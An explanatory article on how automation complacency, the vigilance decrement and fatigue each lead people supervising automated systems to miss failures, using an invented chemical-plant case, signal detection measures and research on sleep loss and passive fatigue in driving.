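# Automation complacency, vigilance decrement and fatigue: how they differ and how to tell them apart

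## Three reasons a person watching a machine misses a failure

Automation complacency, vigilance decrement and fatigue are three reasons a person supervising an automatic system may not notice, or may notice late, that it has stopped doing its job. Automation complacency is checking the system less often or less carefully than the situation calls for, and so missing its failures or catching them late. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals as a continuous watch goes on, with or without automation. Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to perform, caused by sleep loss, time of day, or long or monotonous work. Research on watchkeeping goes back to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Experiments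 on complacency came half a century later.

An invented case shows how hard the three reasons are to tell apart. At 4:40 a.m., an automatic controller is running the process at a chemical plant. An operator in the control room has the job of watching the gauges and stepping in if the controller fails. The pressure in a cooling line drifts above its limit. The controller should open a relief valve and sound an alarm, but it does neither. This is an automation failure, an event that the automation should have handled but didn't, so the person has to catch it. The operator notices the reading twelve minutes later.

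All three explanations fit the missed failure. The controller has run for eleven months without a fault, and the operator has a maintenance log to finish before the shift ends, so the operator may have stopped checking the gauges. The operator has also watched the same displays for ninety minutes without a break, which is long enough for detection to decline. And this is the operator's fourth night shift in a row, after four hours of sleep. The plant's records show a pressure reading, a time and no response, and they would look the same whichever explanation was true, or if all three were.

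The remedies differ, though. Sending the operator home to sleep will do little if a rested colleague would have ignored the gauge too.

### What produces each cause, and what should remove it

Complacency requires both experience of automation that works and other tasks that compete for attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance in 1993. They compared automation whose reliability, the share of events it handles correctly, stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes under automation, operators were substantially worse at detecting failures of the constant automation than of the variable automation. When monitoring was their only task, operators detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

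Automation can be far more reliable in real systems than in laboratory experiments. Operators whose equipment fails once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017).

If that account is right, complacency should shrink when someone removes the competing work, or when the person does more than watch a machine that never errs. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried a form of the second change by passing tasks between person and machine as conditions changed. In one version a model decided the allocation, in another the operator's own performance did, and both improved monitoring. In the control room, the corresponding test would be to relieve the operator of the maintenance log, or to have the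 operator run the cooling line by hand for part of the night.

The vigilance decrement requires an unbroken watch for something rare, but not a second task or a reliable machine. Hemmerich and colleagues define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, and they separate it from arousal, the body's general readiness to react. On their account, the decrement is a failure to keep attention on the chosen target. Low arousal can make that failure worse, but it can also happen to someone who is wide awake. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause of the decrement is still a central open question after more than 75 years of research.

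The time course of the vigilance decrement is better known than its cause. Mackworth's observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Underload on the Road* (2021), which covers partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes of a task and that performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes.

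Interrupting the task undoes much of the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe how Mackworth reduced or eliminated it with a half-hour break, with a telephone call, or by telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which casts doubt on accident reports that recommend reminders to stay alert. Much shorter breaks can also work. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (2022), one-minute breaks between blocks of a visual task brought performance back towards its earlier level.

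Fatigue can begin before the current watch. ICAO's *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, a guidance page from the United Nations aviation agency, defines it as a physiological state of reduced mental or physical capability caused by sleep loss or extended wakefulness, circadian phase (the point in the body clock's daily cycle) or workload. Psychologists also describe passive fatigue, a loss of alertness from monotonous work that demands little action.

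Two processes make the operator sleepy at twenty to five. The pressure to sleep grows with every hour awake, while the body clock's push to stay awake weakens as the night goes on. *Decreased psychomotor vigilance of female shift workers after working night shifts* (2019) attributes night-shift fatigue partly to this combination. Research summarised in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* (2016) also indicates that attention deteriorates progressively over several nights of short sleep, so the fourth night shift is likely to be harder than the first even if the operator sleeps four hours before each.

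Sleep should therefore relieve fatigue that a break during the shift cannot. In *Assessment of effects of total sleep deprivation and subsequent recovery sleep* (2021), people who had gone without sleep spent one recovery night at home, sleeping at least nine hours. Their fatigue dropped significantly, and their reaction times on a simple alertness test recovered fully. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (2022), a review of how to schedule controllers' work, cites studies in which attention improved after a break for only the first half hour back at the desk. It recommends night breaks long enough for a short sleep.

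These differences don't reliably identify the cause of a missed failure on a single night. In the laboratory, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes and most of the vigilance decrement occurs within 15 to 30, so timing alone cannot separate them. Whether the operator had a second task is a stronger clue, because complacency depended on one in the 1993 experiment, while the vigilance decrement occurs without one. The causes also interact, as Hemmerich and colleagues report that sleep deprivation worsens the vigilance decrement. A tired operator may therefore decline faster than a rested one over the same ninety minutes.

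Inconsistent vocabulary also makes the three harder to tell apart. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) treats the vigilance decrement as a common indicator of fatigue, while other researchers keep the two separate. Sleep researchers measure the effects of lost sleep with a reaction-time test called the psychomotor vigilance task, so a paper with "vigilance" in its title may be about fatigue and not involve a long watch.

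### When checking too little counts as complacency

Complacency needs a more careful definition than the other two, because monitoring "too little" implies a standard. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) uses a three-part working definition from a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Complacency occurs when a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result, through a missed failure, a wrong action or a late response. This definition concerns behaviour, whereas the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has described complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction.

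The control-room operator clearly meets the first condition, and the response was clearly late. The middle condition is harder to establish. Suppose the plant's procedures require a look at the cooling-line gauge every five minutes. An operator who looked every twenty minutes fell below that standard. If the operator looked every five minutes but didn't register the reading, the checks met the standard and the miss must have another explanation. Without a record of the checks, nobody can tell which happened.

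Merritt and colleagues also report the objection that inferring complacency only from errors is somewhat circular. If the missed gauge is the only evidence of complacency, complacency cannot explain why the operator missed it. Some researchers therefore propose comparing how often a person checks with an optimal rate, whether or not anything went wrong. This avoids the circularity, but someone then has to work out the optimal rate, which depends on how often the system fails, how serious a failure would be and what else the person has to do. With a very reliable system, moving attention to other work may even be rational, so an operator who looks careless after an accident may have been dividing attention sensibly before it.

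### Measuring how detection changed

A second problem for researchers who study watchkeeping is that a falling detection rate can mean different things. They address it with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) sets out the basics. Each reading on the gauge either contains a signal (a fault) or does not, and the operator either reports a fault or stays silent. A hit is reporting a real fault, a miss is staying silent about one, a false alarm is reporting a fault that is not there, and a correct rejection is staying silent about a normal reading.

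Signal detection theory assumes that every reading gives the operator some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty readings give more on average, but the evidence varies for both faulty and normal readings, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The operator reports a fault when the evidence passes a threshold, called the response criterion and written c. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions and measures how well the operator can tell faulty readings from normal ones.

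Both come from two observed rates. H is the share of signals that the person reports, and F is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A positive c means a strict observer who reports reluctantly, and a negative c means a lenient one.

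Suppose the plant runs a simulator exercise with many faults. The numbers here are invented. Early in the watch, the operator reports 90% of the faulty readings and raises a false alarm on 10% of the normal ones. Then d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56, and c = 0. Late in the watch, the operator reports only 80% of the faults. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| Invented case | H | F | d′ | c |
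|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Late, stricter criterion | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2.59 | 0.45 |
| Late, lower sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.08 |
| Late, ignores one reading in nine | 0.80 | 0.09 | 2.19 | 0.25 |

If the false-alarm rate is 0.04, hits and false alarms have both fallen. The operator distinguishes faults from normal readings about as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting one. If the rate is 0.16, hits have fallen while false alarms have risen, which means faulty and normal readings have become harder to tell apart. Because the detection rate is 80% in both cases, a researcher who recorded only hits could not tell whether the operator had become more reluctant to report faults or worse at seeing them.

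In the last row, the operator judges eight readings out of nine exactly as well as at the start, with the same criterion, but has a lapse on the ninth and does not process it at all. These lapses remove a ninth of the hits and a ninth of the false alarms, so the formulas give a moderate loss of sensitivity and a moderately stricter criterion, although neither occurred. Klein and Feltmate point out more generally that a stretch without any responses is hard to distinguish from a combination of these two changes. Neither d′ nor c can identify a miss that happened because the operator never looked at the gauge.

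This matters because all three causes can produce lapses. The operator may have been writing in the log, thinking about something else after ninety minutes of watching, or briefly asleep. The two measures describe how detection changed, but not why.

These measures are also weak where they would be most useful, when people watch for rare events. Such observers often raise almost no false alarms, so their false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that a stricter criterion then becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity. For example, if the false-alarm rate (F) stays at 0.01 while the hit rate (H) drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the calculated d′ falls from about 3.61 to 3.17, even if the operator has only become more reluctant to report.

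The real night in the control room had only one fault and one miss, which is too little to calculate a rate. An investigator would need evidence beyond the miss itself: where the operator had been looking and how often, what other work was under way, when the last break ended, and how much the operator had slept that week.

| Cause | Trigger | Time course | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Experience of consistently reliable automation, together with competing work | About 20 minutes under automation in the 1993 experiment | Less competing work; passing tasks between person and machine |
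| Vigilance decrement | An uninterrupted watch for rare signals | Steepest in the first 15 to 30 minutes, then flatter | A break, an interruption or feedback on performance |
| Fatigue | Sleep loss, long wakefulness, time of day, workload or monotony | Grows with hours awake and over successive short nights; varies with the body clock | Sleep; a break helps for a short time |

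## Vigilance decrement: how detection declines during a long watch

Much of the research on the vigilance decrement builds on an experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948. His clock test simplified the task of wartime radar observers. A single hand moved around a blank clock face in small steps, about one every second. Twelve times in each half-hour of the two-hour watch, the hand jumped two steps at once, and observers had to report it. Detection accuracy fell most steeply in the first 30 minutes, by about 10%, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on monitoring by tank crews and similar teams.

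The observers in the experiment had no automation to detect the double jumps for them and no competing task, so automation complacency cannot explain why they missed more jumps as time went on.

Other laboratories obtained similar curves. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

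The psychologist Michael Posner noted in 1975 that when items arrive quickly, performance falls by a similar amount whether signals are frequent or infrequent. The pace of ordinary, non-signal events, however, has a strong effect. People who must inspect 30 items a minute generally do worse than people who inspect five, even if an item is equally likely to be a signal at both rates. Regular timing helps because observers can rest briefly between items. When Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, performance got worse.

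### What declines

Researchers using signal detection theory disagreed early on about why detection declines during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers adopt a stricter response criterion (c) as the watch goes on. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a fall in sensitivity (d′). Klein and Feltmate suggest that the pace of the tasks may explain the conflict, since Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds and Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less often. Mackworth found support for this explanation in 1965, when sensitivity fell if non-signals came quickly and held steady if they came slowly.

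In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when a fast pace coincides with a load on memory. He tested this with sounds, over three 15-minute blocks. Some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Each task ran at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that people became more reluctant to report a signal. But sensitivity, measured by d′, fell only in the group that had to compare from memory at the fast pace.

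Klein and Feltmate aren't sure that memory is the critical difference. The louder tone closely resembled the tones around it, so listeners may instead have habituated to that kind of sound. This would not impair detection of a tone hidden among noise bursts in the same way.

A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues suggested that loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Most conditions showed some loss, with an average effect size of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. In tasks where people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the predicted loss still depended on pace, rising from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest.

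In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity could result from how it is measured. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that people raise almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion can be mistaken for lower sensitivity.

In one experiment, researchers asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group saw these names mixed with the names of everyday objects. For the other group, the researchers replaced some of the objects with lures, which were creatures that do not have four legs. The lures appeared as often as the targets and were easier to mistake for them. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity as the task went on when the researchers counted every response. This loss disappeared when they compared the targets with the lures alone, although people still became stricter about when to respond.

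Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had neglected decades of evidence. They also pointed out that a false-alarm rate near zero can distort the measured criterion as well as d′. This is a fair objection to ruling out a sensitivity loss, but it doesn't make the older estimates of that loss more reliable. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts, but think it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss for every kind of watch.

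A better test is to vary how obvious the signals are. A researcher could show the control-room operator pressures ranging from plainly normal to dangerously high, then plot the share of readings the operator reports as faults at each pressure, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. If the operator becomes stricter, the whole curve moves towards higher pressures. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep, because the operator confuses more of the readings on either side of the limit. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an operator who isn't processing the display will miss even an extreme reading. Guesses raise the bottom, because the operator sometimes reports a fault when the pressure is plainly normal.

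In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) fitted psychometric curves to the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults. By the last block, participants had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. An online replication by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task. Earlier analysis of those data had pointed to a loss of sensitivity, but when the researchers fitted curves, lapses accounted for the apparent loss.

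McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding of these tests in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. They had 356 people judge whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. The researchers showed the marks in moving visual noise 40 times a minute to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. People became stricter about reporting a signal, lapsed more often and, when they guessed, were less likely to guess that a signal was there. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and traced that result to a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion with a continuous performance task, in which items follow one another without a break.

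The evidence now best supports a stricter criterion and more lapses as explanations of the decrement, and the case for a general loss of sensitivity has weakened considerably. However, the 138 conditions in the 1995 meta-analysis cover many more kinds of task than the psychometric studies. Klein and Feltmate recommend repeating that survey of tasks with methods that avoid the artefacts.

The decline can also be slight. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to judge whether columns of three-digit readings came from a normal source or a signal source, a task closer to checking gauges than to looking for a faint mark. People lapsed more often in the last four minutes than in the first four, but they also estimated the average reading more accurately. These changes partly cancelled out, and their effect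 on what people reported was modest.

The criterion becomes stricter because people who are new to a task tend to expect more signals than appear. They report too many at first, then fewer as they learn the true rate. In 1978 Angus Craig examined 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. According to Fraulini and colleagues, Craig considered the shift an unfortunate result of poor training. An operator who already knows how rare faults are should therefore show a smaller shift.

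### Why attention fails

Learning the true signal rate can explain why people become stricter, but not why they lapse or why sensitivity might fall. The four main explanations for these changes differ on whether a long watch uses up attention or redirects it.

According to resource depletion theory, watching is hard work. Each judgement draws on a limited supply of attention, and an unbroken watch uses that supply faster than it can recover. As attention runs low, the observer gets worse at telling signals from non-signals. Of the four explanations, this one is closest to the view that the decrement is a kind of fatigue.

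People who do vigilance tasks report high workload and stress. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, used questionnaires on both to argue against the idea that observers have stopped trying. Fraulini and colleagues describe physiological evidence from studies in which blood flow in the brain sped up when people began a watch and then slowed, with a larger drop when the task required comparison from memory. Tasks that load working memory more heavily can also produce steeper losses. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember other information.

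The blood-flow evidence has an obvious weakness, because flow could slow when people put in less effort, not only when they run out of a mental resource. The depletion theory also predicts that people will lose sensitivity during a fast, difficult task, but participants in the 2026 psychometric study didn't, which is a more direct problem for the theory.

Underload theories assume the opposite, that the task demands too little. Responding becomes automatic, attention drifts to other thoughts, and the observer misses signals. This fits the increase in lapses well. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) supports models in which mind wandering directly contributes to the decline in performance over time. Lupiáñez and colleagues also describe a study by Schwartzman and colleagues in which unrelated thoughts became more frequent as performance declined, even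 over short periods.

People report high workload during vigilance tasks, and harder tasks often produce a steeper decline. These findings do not fit well with the idea that detection declines because the task demands too little. Mind wandering could also result from whatever causes the decline, rather than being the cause itself. Jumping spiders show a decrement too. In one comparison, their detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while that of humans fell from about 80% to 70%. The spiders may have declined for a different reason, but it is harder to explain their decline by daydreaming.

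A third account, the resource-control theory of Thomson, Besner and Smilek, is an attempt to combine effort with mind wandering. In this theory, the total amount of attention stays constant, but keeping it on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking towards a goal. As control weakens, more attention goes to unrelated thoughts and less to the display. Watching can therefore be effortful even though attention never runs out. Studies in which paying people for good performance improved their vigilance support this account, since money can change where attention goes but shouldn't replenish it. The theory is less clear about why control weakens. It is also hard to test separately from its rivals, because a falling hit rate alone doesn't show whether control failed or the person chose to think about something else.

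According to the opportunity-cost explanation, attention shifts because people watching a display give up the chance to do or think about other things. If little happens, the watch comes to seem less worthwhile than the alternatives, and they move some of their attention elsewhere. On this view, making the task more rewarding should slow the decline. Lupiáñez and colleagues report that it did in recent studies by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues. Greater motivation and interest limited the growth of mind wandering and media multitasking (turning to other media during the task), and performance declined less.

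This explanation does not easily fit the wartime radar observers, who had strong reasons to find submarines and still missed more as time passed. Mackworth could not prevent the decline by urging people to be attentive, which is also hard to explain by a simple lack of motivation. Neither result rules out opportunity cost, since a person can care deeply about the outcome of a watch and still find the next minute of it unrewarding.

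Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested whether the decrement occurs because a mental resource is depleted or because people redirect their attention. They reasoned that feedback might motivate people to try harder throughout a task but could not restore a depleted resource. If depletion causes the decrement, people who receive feedback should do better overall but still decline at the usual rate.

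In the first experiment, 595 students watched for a zero among Ds and backward Ds, which flashed up about once a second for nine minutes. Everyone had a ten-second pause between blocks, when about half the students also saw their accuracy for the previous block. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell markedly in the group without feedback (effect size 0.60) and hardly changed in the group with feedback. Part of this difference arose because the feedback group improved early on. Measured from the second block, sensitivity declined in both groups, with an effect size of 0.27 with feedback and 0.50 without. An 18-minute version with 99 students produced a similar pattern.

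In the third experiment, with 281 students at another university, feedback made no difference to performance or to the decline. These students were already better at the task, and the researchers suggest that differences in cognitive ability may explain why feedback had helped only the earlier groups. The first two results are still difficult to explain by depletion alone. But Robison and colleagues measured sensitivity with d′, so some of the change could have come from lapses. They also grouped the resource control and opportunity cost theories together because their predictions are so similar, so the experiments provide no evidence for one over the other.

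Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case, and Lupiáñez and colleagues reach much the same view. At the plant, the remedy would depend on the explanation. An operator whose mental resources are depleted probably needs rest, but if attention has drifted, feedback or more interesting work might help without a break.

### Does the decrement appear in real jobs?

Some critics think laboratory tasks create much of the decrement they are supposed to measure. The tasks are tedious and unfamiliar, and the people doing them are often students with little at stake. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that much of the research is somewhat unrealistic, partly because researchers have changed the tasks to suit their methods.

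Harry Jerison described one such disagreement in 1977. Applying signal detection theory requires false alarms, and observers in vigilance studies make very few. The psychologist Donald Norman thought experimenters should alter the task until people made more. Jerison replied that doing so might remove the features that made the task useful for studying sustained attention.

Targets are much more frequent in modern vigilance tasks than in Mackworth's clock test, where fewer than 1% of the hand's movements were signals. About 17% of the items were targets in the experiments by Robison and colleagues, and 20% were in the number-reading task by Gyles and colleagues. These experiments can show how attention changes over a few minutes, but plant faults are much rarer than the targets, so the hit rates cannot predict how often an experienced operator will miss a fault that occurs once a year.

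Experience should reduce some parts of the decline. Experienced workers already know how often signals occur, so they have less reason to become stricter about what they report as a signal during a shift. Practice can also make detection nearly automatic. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider in which people practised over several hundred trials until they could detect certain targets with little effort. Their detection of those targets stayed stable throughout the watch, but their performance declined on tasks that still needed deliberate attention.

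The number of displays also makes a difference, though the results conflict. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays, their detection declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used far more complex tasks, with 6 to 36 signal sources, and found little or no decrement over several hours. Their observers missed many signals, both early and late in the watch. The same could be true in a control room with dozens of gauges, so an investigator cannot assume that an operator who missed a signal after ninety minutes did so because of the time on watch.

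Evidence from outside the standard laboratory task suggests that the decrement is real. The problem was first noticed in working radar observers, although their long patrol flights would also have tired them. Robison and colleagues describe research in which soldiers trained with feedback to detect improvised explosive devices. The training improved their later performance, but their performance still declined during the test. Gyles and colleagues cite decrements in more naturalistic tasks, including one in which people monitored an automated system for a single failure.

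Studies of professionals can be hard to interpret when automation is part of the job. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, studied professional air traffic controllers in two 45-minute simulations based on real traffic at Munich airport. One simulation adjusted the level of automation during the session, and the other automated most of the work and left the controllers to supervise. The researchers identified patterns of brain activity associated with low vigilance that closely resembled those they had found in students doing a reaction-time test. But the mostly automated simulation gave the controllers less to do as well as a long period of watching, so a difference between the two simulations could come from the automation, the monotony or the time on task.

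## Fatigue: sleep loss, time of day and monotonous work

Fatigue during a watch can come from a lack of sleep or from the work itself. *Managing neurobehavioral capability when social expediency trumps biological imperatives* (Spaeth, Goel and Dinges, 2012) separates four sleep-related sources: hours awake, sleep debt built up over recent days, the time on a person's body clock, and sleep inertia, the grogginess right after waking. Any of them could affect the operator at the chemical plant, and they don't all increase or decrease at the same time.

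If the operator slept from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., they have been awake for less than 15 hours at 4:40 a.m., which is an ordinary day for most people. Sleep debt is a bigger problem than time awake, because it makes the pressure to sleep rise faster within each day. The body clock adds to the debt by promoting wakefulness during the day, when the operator is trying to sleep. Spaeth and colleagues report that night workers sleep two to four hours less a day than day workers, so people on a run of night shifts tend to build up sleep debt as well as working at a bad time of day.

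A nap during the shift would reduce the pressure to sleep, but sleep inertia could impair the operator for a while afterwards. The severity depends partly on how deeply the operator was sleeping when the nap ended. An operator who woke at 4:35 might miss the gauge because of sleep inertia.

### Lapses, microsleeps and how to measure them

Lost sleep makes attention erratic. A sleep-deprived person may respond normally several times, then very late once, then normally again. According to the state instability theory, the involuntary pressure to fall asleep competes with the person's effort to stay awake, and the balance shifts from moment to moment. The person sometimes has a microsleep, a very brief episode of sleep that occurs despite efforts to stay awake, and may not notice it. With enough sleep loss, microsleeps can turn into sleep attacks, from which a person does not wake without outside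 stimulation.

Chong and Baldwin describe local sleep, in which some brain regions briefly show the slow electrical waves of sleep while others remain awake. It becomes more common the longer a person stays awake, particularly in heavily used regions. This might help explain how someone can sit upright with open eyes and still miss what is in front of them.

Researchers measure this instability with the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT). *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) describes the standard version, in which a person watches a box on a screen for ten minutes. At random intervals of two to ten seconds, a millisecond counter appears in the box, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible to stop it. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse, so a PVT lapse doesn't have to be a complete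 failure to respond and may be a microsleep or just a slow reaction. Pressing before the counter appears, or less than a tenth of a second after, counts as a false start.

The PVT has no non-signals to reject, so researchers cannot use it to calculate sensitivity (d′) or the response criterion (c). False starts still allow a loose comparison with the vigilance decrement. False alarms usually decrease during a long watch, but sleep-deprived people make more false starts as well as more lapses, which looks more like unsteady control than caution.

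Basner and Dinges advise against using the average response time as the main measure, because a few very long responses can dominate it. For example, if someone responds in 250 milliseconds nineteen times and takes ten seconds once, the average is about 740 milliseconds. Basner and Dinges prefer to count lapses, or to convert each time to a speed before averaging. In this example, the average speed is 3.8 responses per second, close to the 4.0 that the person would have scored without the long lapse.

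### What two weeks of short sleep does

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, used the PVT and other tests to find out whether people can adapt to short sleep. They studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and others went three nights without sleep.

Performance on every cognitive task worsened day after day in the four-hour and six-hour groups. By the end of the two weeks, people who had spent six hours or less in bed each night performed as poorly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of this. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first, then changed little, and did not clearly distinguish the six-hour group from the four-hour group. An operator's report of feeling fine after several short nights is therefore weak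 evidence of alertness.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the lapses and found that, in all the groups, lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time participants had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. By this rule, someone awake for 20 hours a day builds up about 4.2 excess hours daily, or almost 17 after four days. This is only a rough guide to the operator's condition, because the participants slept at night and the operator slept during the day.

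Recovery from repeated short nights can be slow. Spaeth and colleagues describe an experiment in which 142 people spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had one recovery night ranging from no sleep to ten hours in bed. Longer recovery nights led to fewer PVT lapses, but even people given ten hours did not return to their earlier level. In other studies, PVT performance remained below normal after as many as seven recovery nights of eight hours. People may recover faster from a short period of total sleep loss, but one good night before the next shift might not be enough for an operator who has slept badly all week.

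People also differ greatly in how much sleep loss affects them, and these differences persist when researchers retest the same people. Two operators with the same roster and the same sleep could be impaired to very different degrees at 4:40 a.m.

### Active and passive fatigue

Work can tire even people who have slept well. In 2001 the psychologists Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished two kinds of fatigue that it can cause. Active fatigue comes from making continuous adjustments for a long time, as when a driver steers and brakes through heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never requires action. It might affect a driver using cruise control on an empty motorway, or an operator whose controller has run for eleven months without a fault.

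In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013) tested this distinction in two experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned 108 students to drives of 10, 30 or 50 minutes under one of three conditions. To induce active fatigue, the researchers simulated frequent gusts of wind that forced drivers to keep correcting their steering and speed. To induce passive fatigue, they automated the car completely and told drivers to watch for a symbol that would indicate an automation failure. The symbol never appeared. A control group drove normally.

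The students rated their task engagement (their energy, motivation and concentration) before and after the drive. Across all three conditions, engagement fell by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. It fell most in the automated car (partial eta squared 0.74), less in the control group (0.32) and least in the gusts (0.14). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside. Distress, by contrast, rose most among drivers in the gusts.

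An earlier report on this work, *Fatigue States are Multidimensional* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2007), shows how quickly passive fatigue can develop. Engagement in the automated car fell rapidly over the first ten minutes and more gradually after that. However, different students did the 10-, 30- and 50-minute drives, with only 12 in each group, so this pattern comes from comparing groups rather than tracking the same students through a whole drive.

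The second experiment tested whether these states affected safety. Another 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the three conditions, then all drove manually for four minutes on a straight road without gusts. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

Students who had been in the automated car took 1.38 seconds on average to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds in the control group and 1.16 seconds in the group that had driven through gusts. They took 1.02 seconds to steer away, while the gust group took 0.65. Most drivers hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car. Engagement after this drive was significantly lower in the automated group than in the gust group, though neither differed significantly from the control group.

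Before the van appeared, the students from the automated car had kept a steadier position in their lane than those from the gust group, so their steering was a misleading sign of how alert they were.

The slow braking is good evidence that passive fatigue differs from automation complacency. Drivers were no longer supervising the automation when the van pulled out, so the delay did not come from checking it too little. Fatigue may not explain the whole delay, because these drivers had only just taken control of the car, while the others had been steering and braking throughout. Some of the delay could come from that lack of recent practice. The automation never failed during the study, so the results don't show whether passive fatigue makes people miss automation failures.

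Later work suggests that the onset of passive fatigue depends on what researchers measure. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (2021), drivers began to perform worse on a detection task at 40 minutes, much later than the first loss of engagement in the simulator study.

The surroundings may also affect how soon passive fatigue develops. SWOV's *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, a guidance page from the Dutch road safety institute, attributes this fatigue to having too little to do rather than too little to look at. The 2007 report partly supports this. When the researchers made the scenery and road more interesting in their second experiment, drivers lost less engagement in the first ten minutes, but after 30 minutes in the automated car they had lost about as much as in the first experiment.

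### Is the vigilance decrement a form of fatigue?

Passive fatigue is hard to distinguish from the vigilance decrement. A rested person who supervises automation for half an hour may lose interest and then miss a signal, and researchers could reasonably use either term for this.

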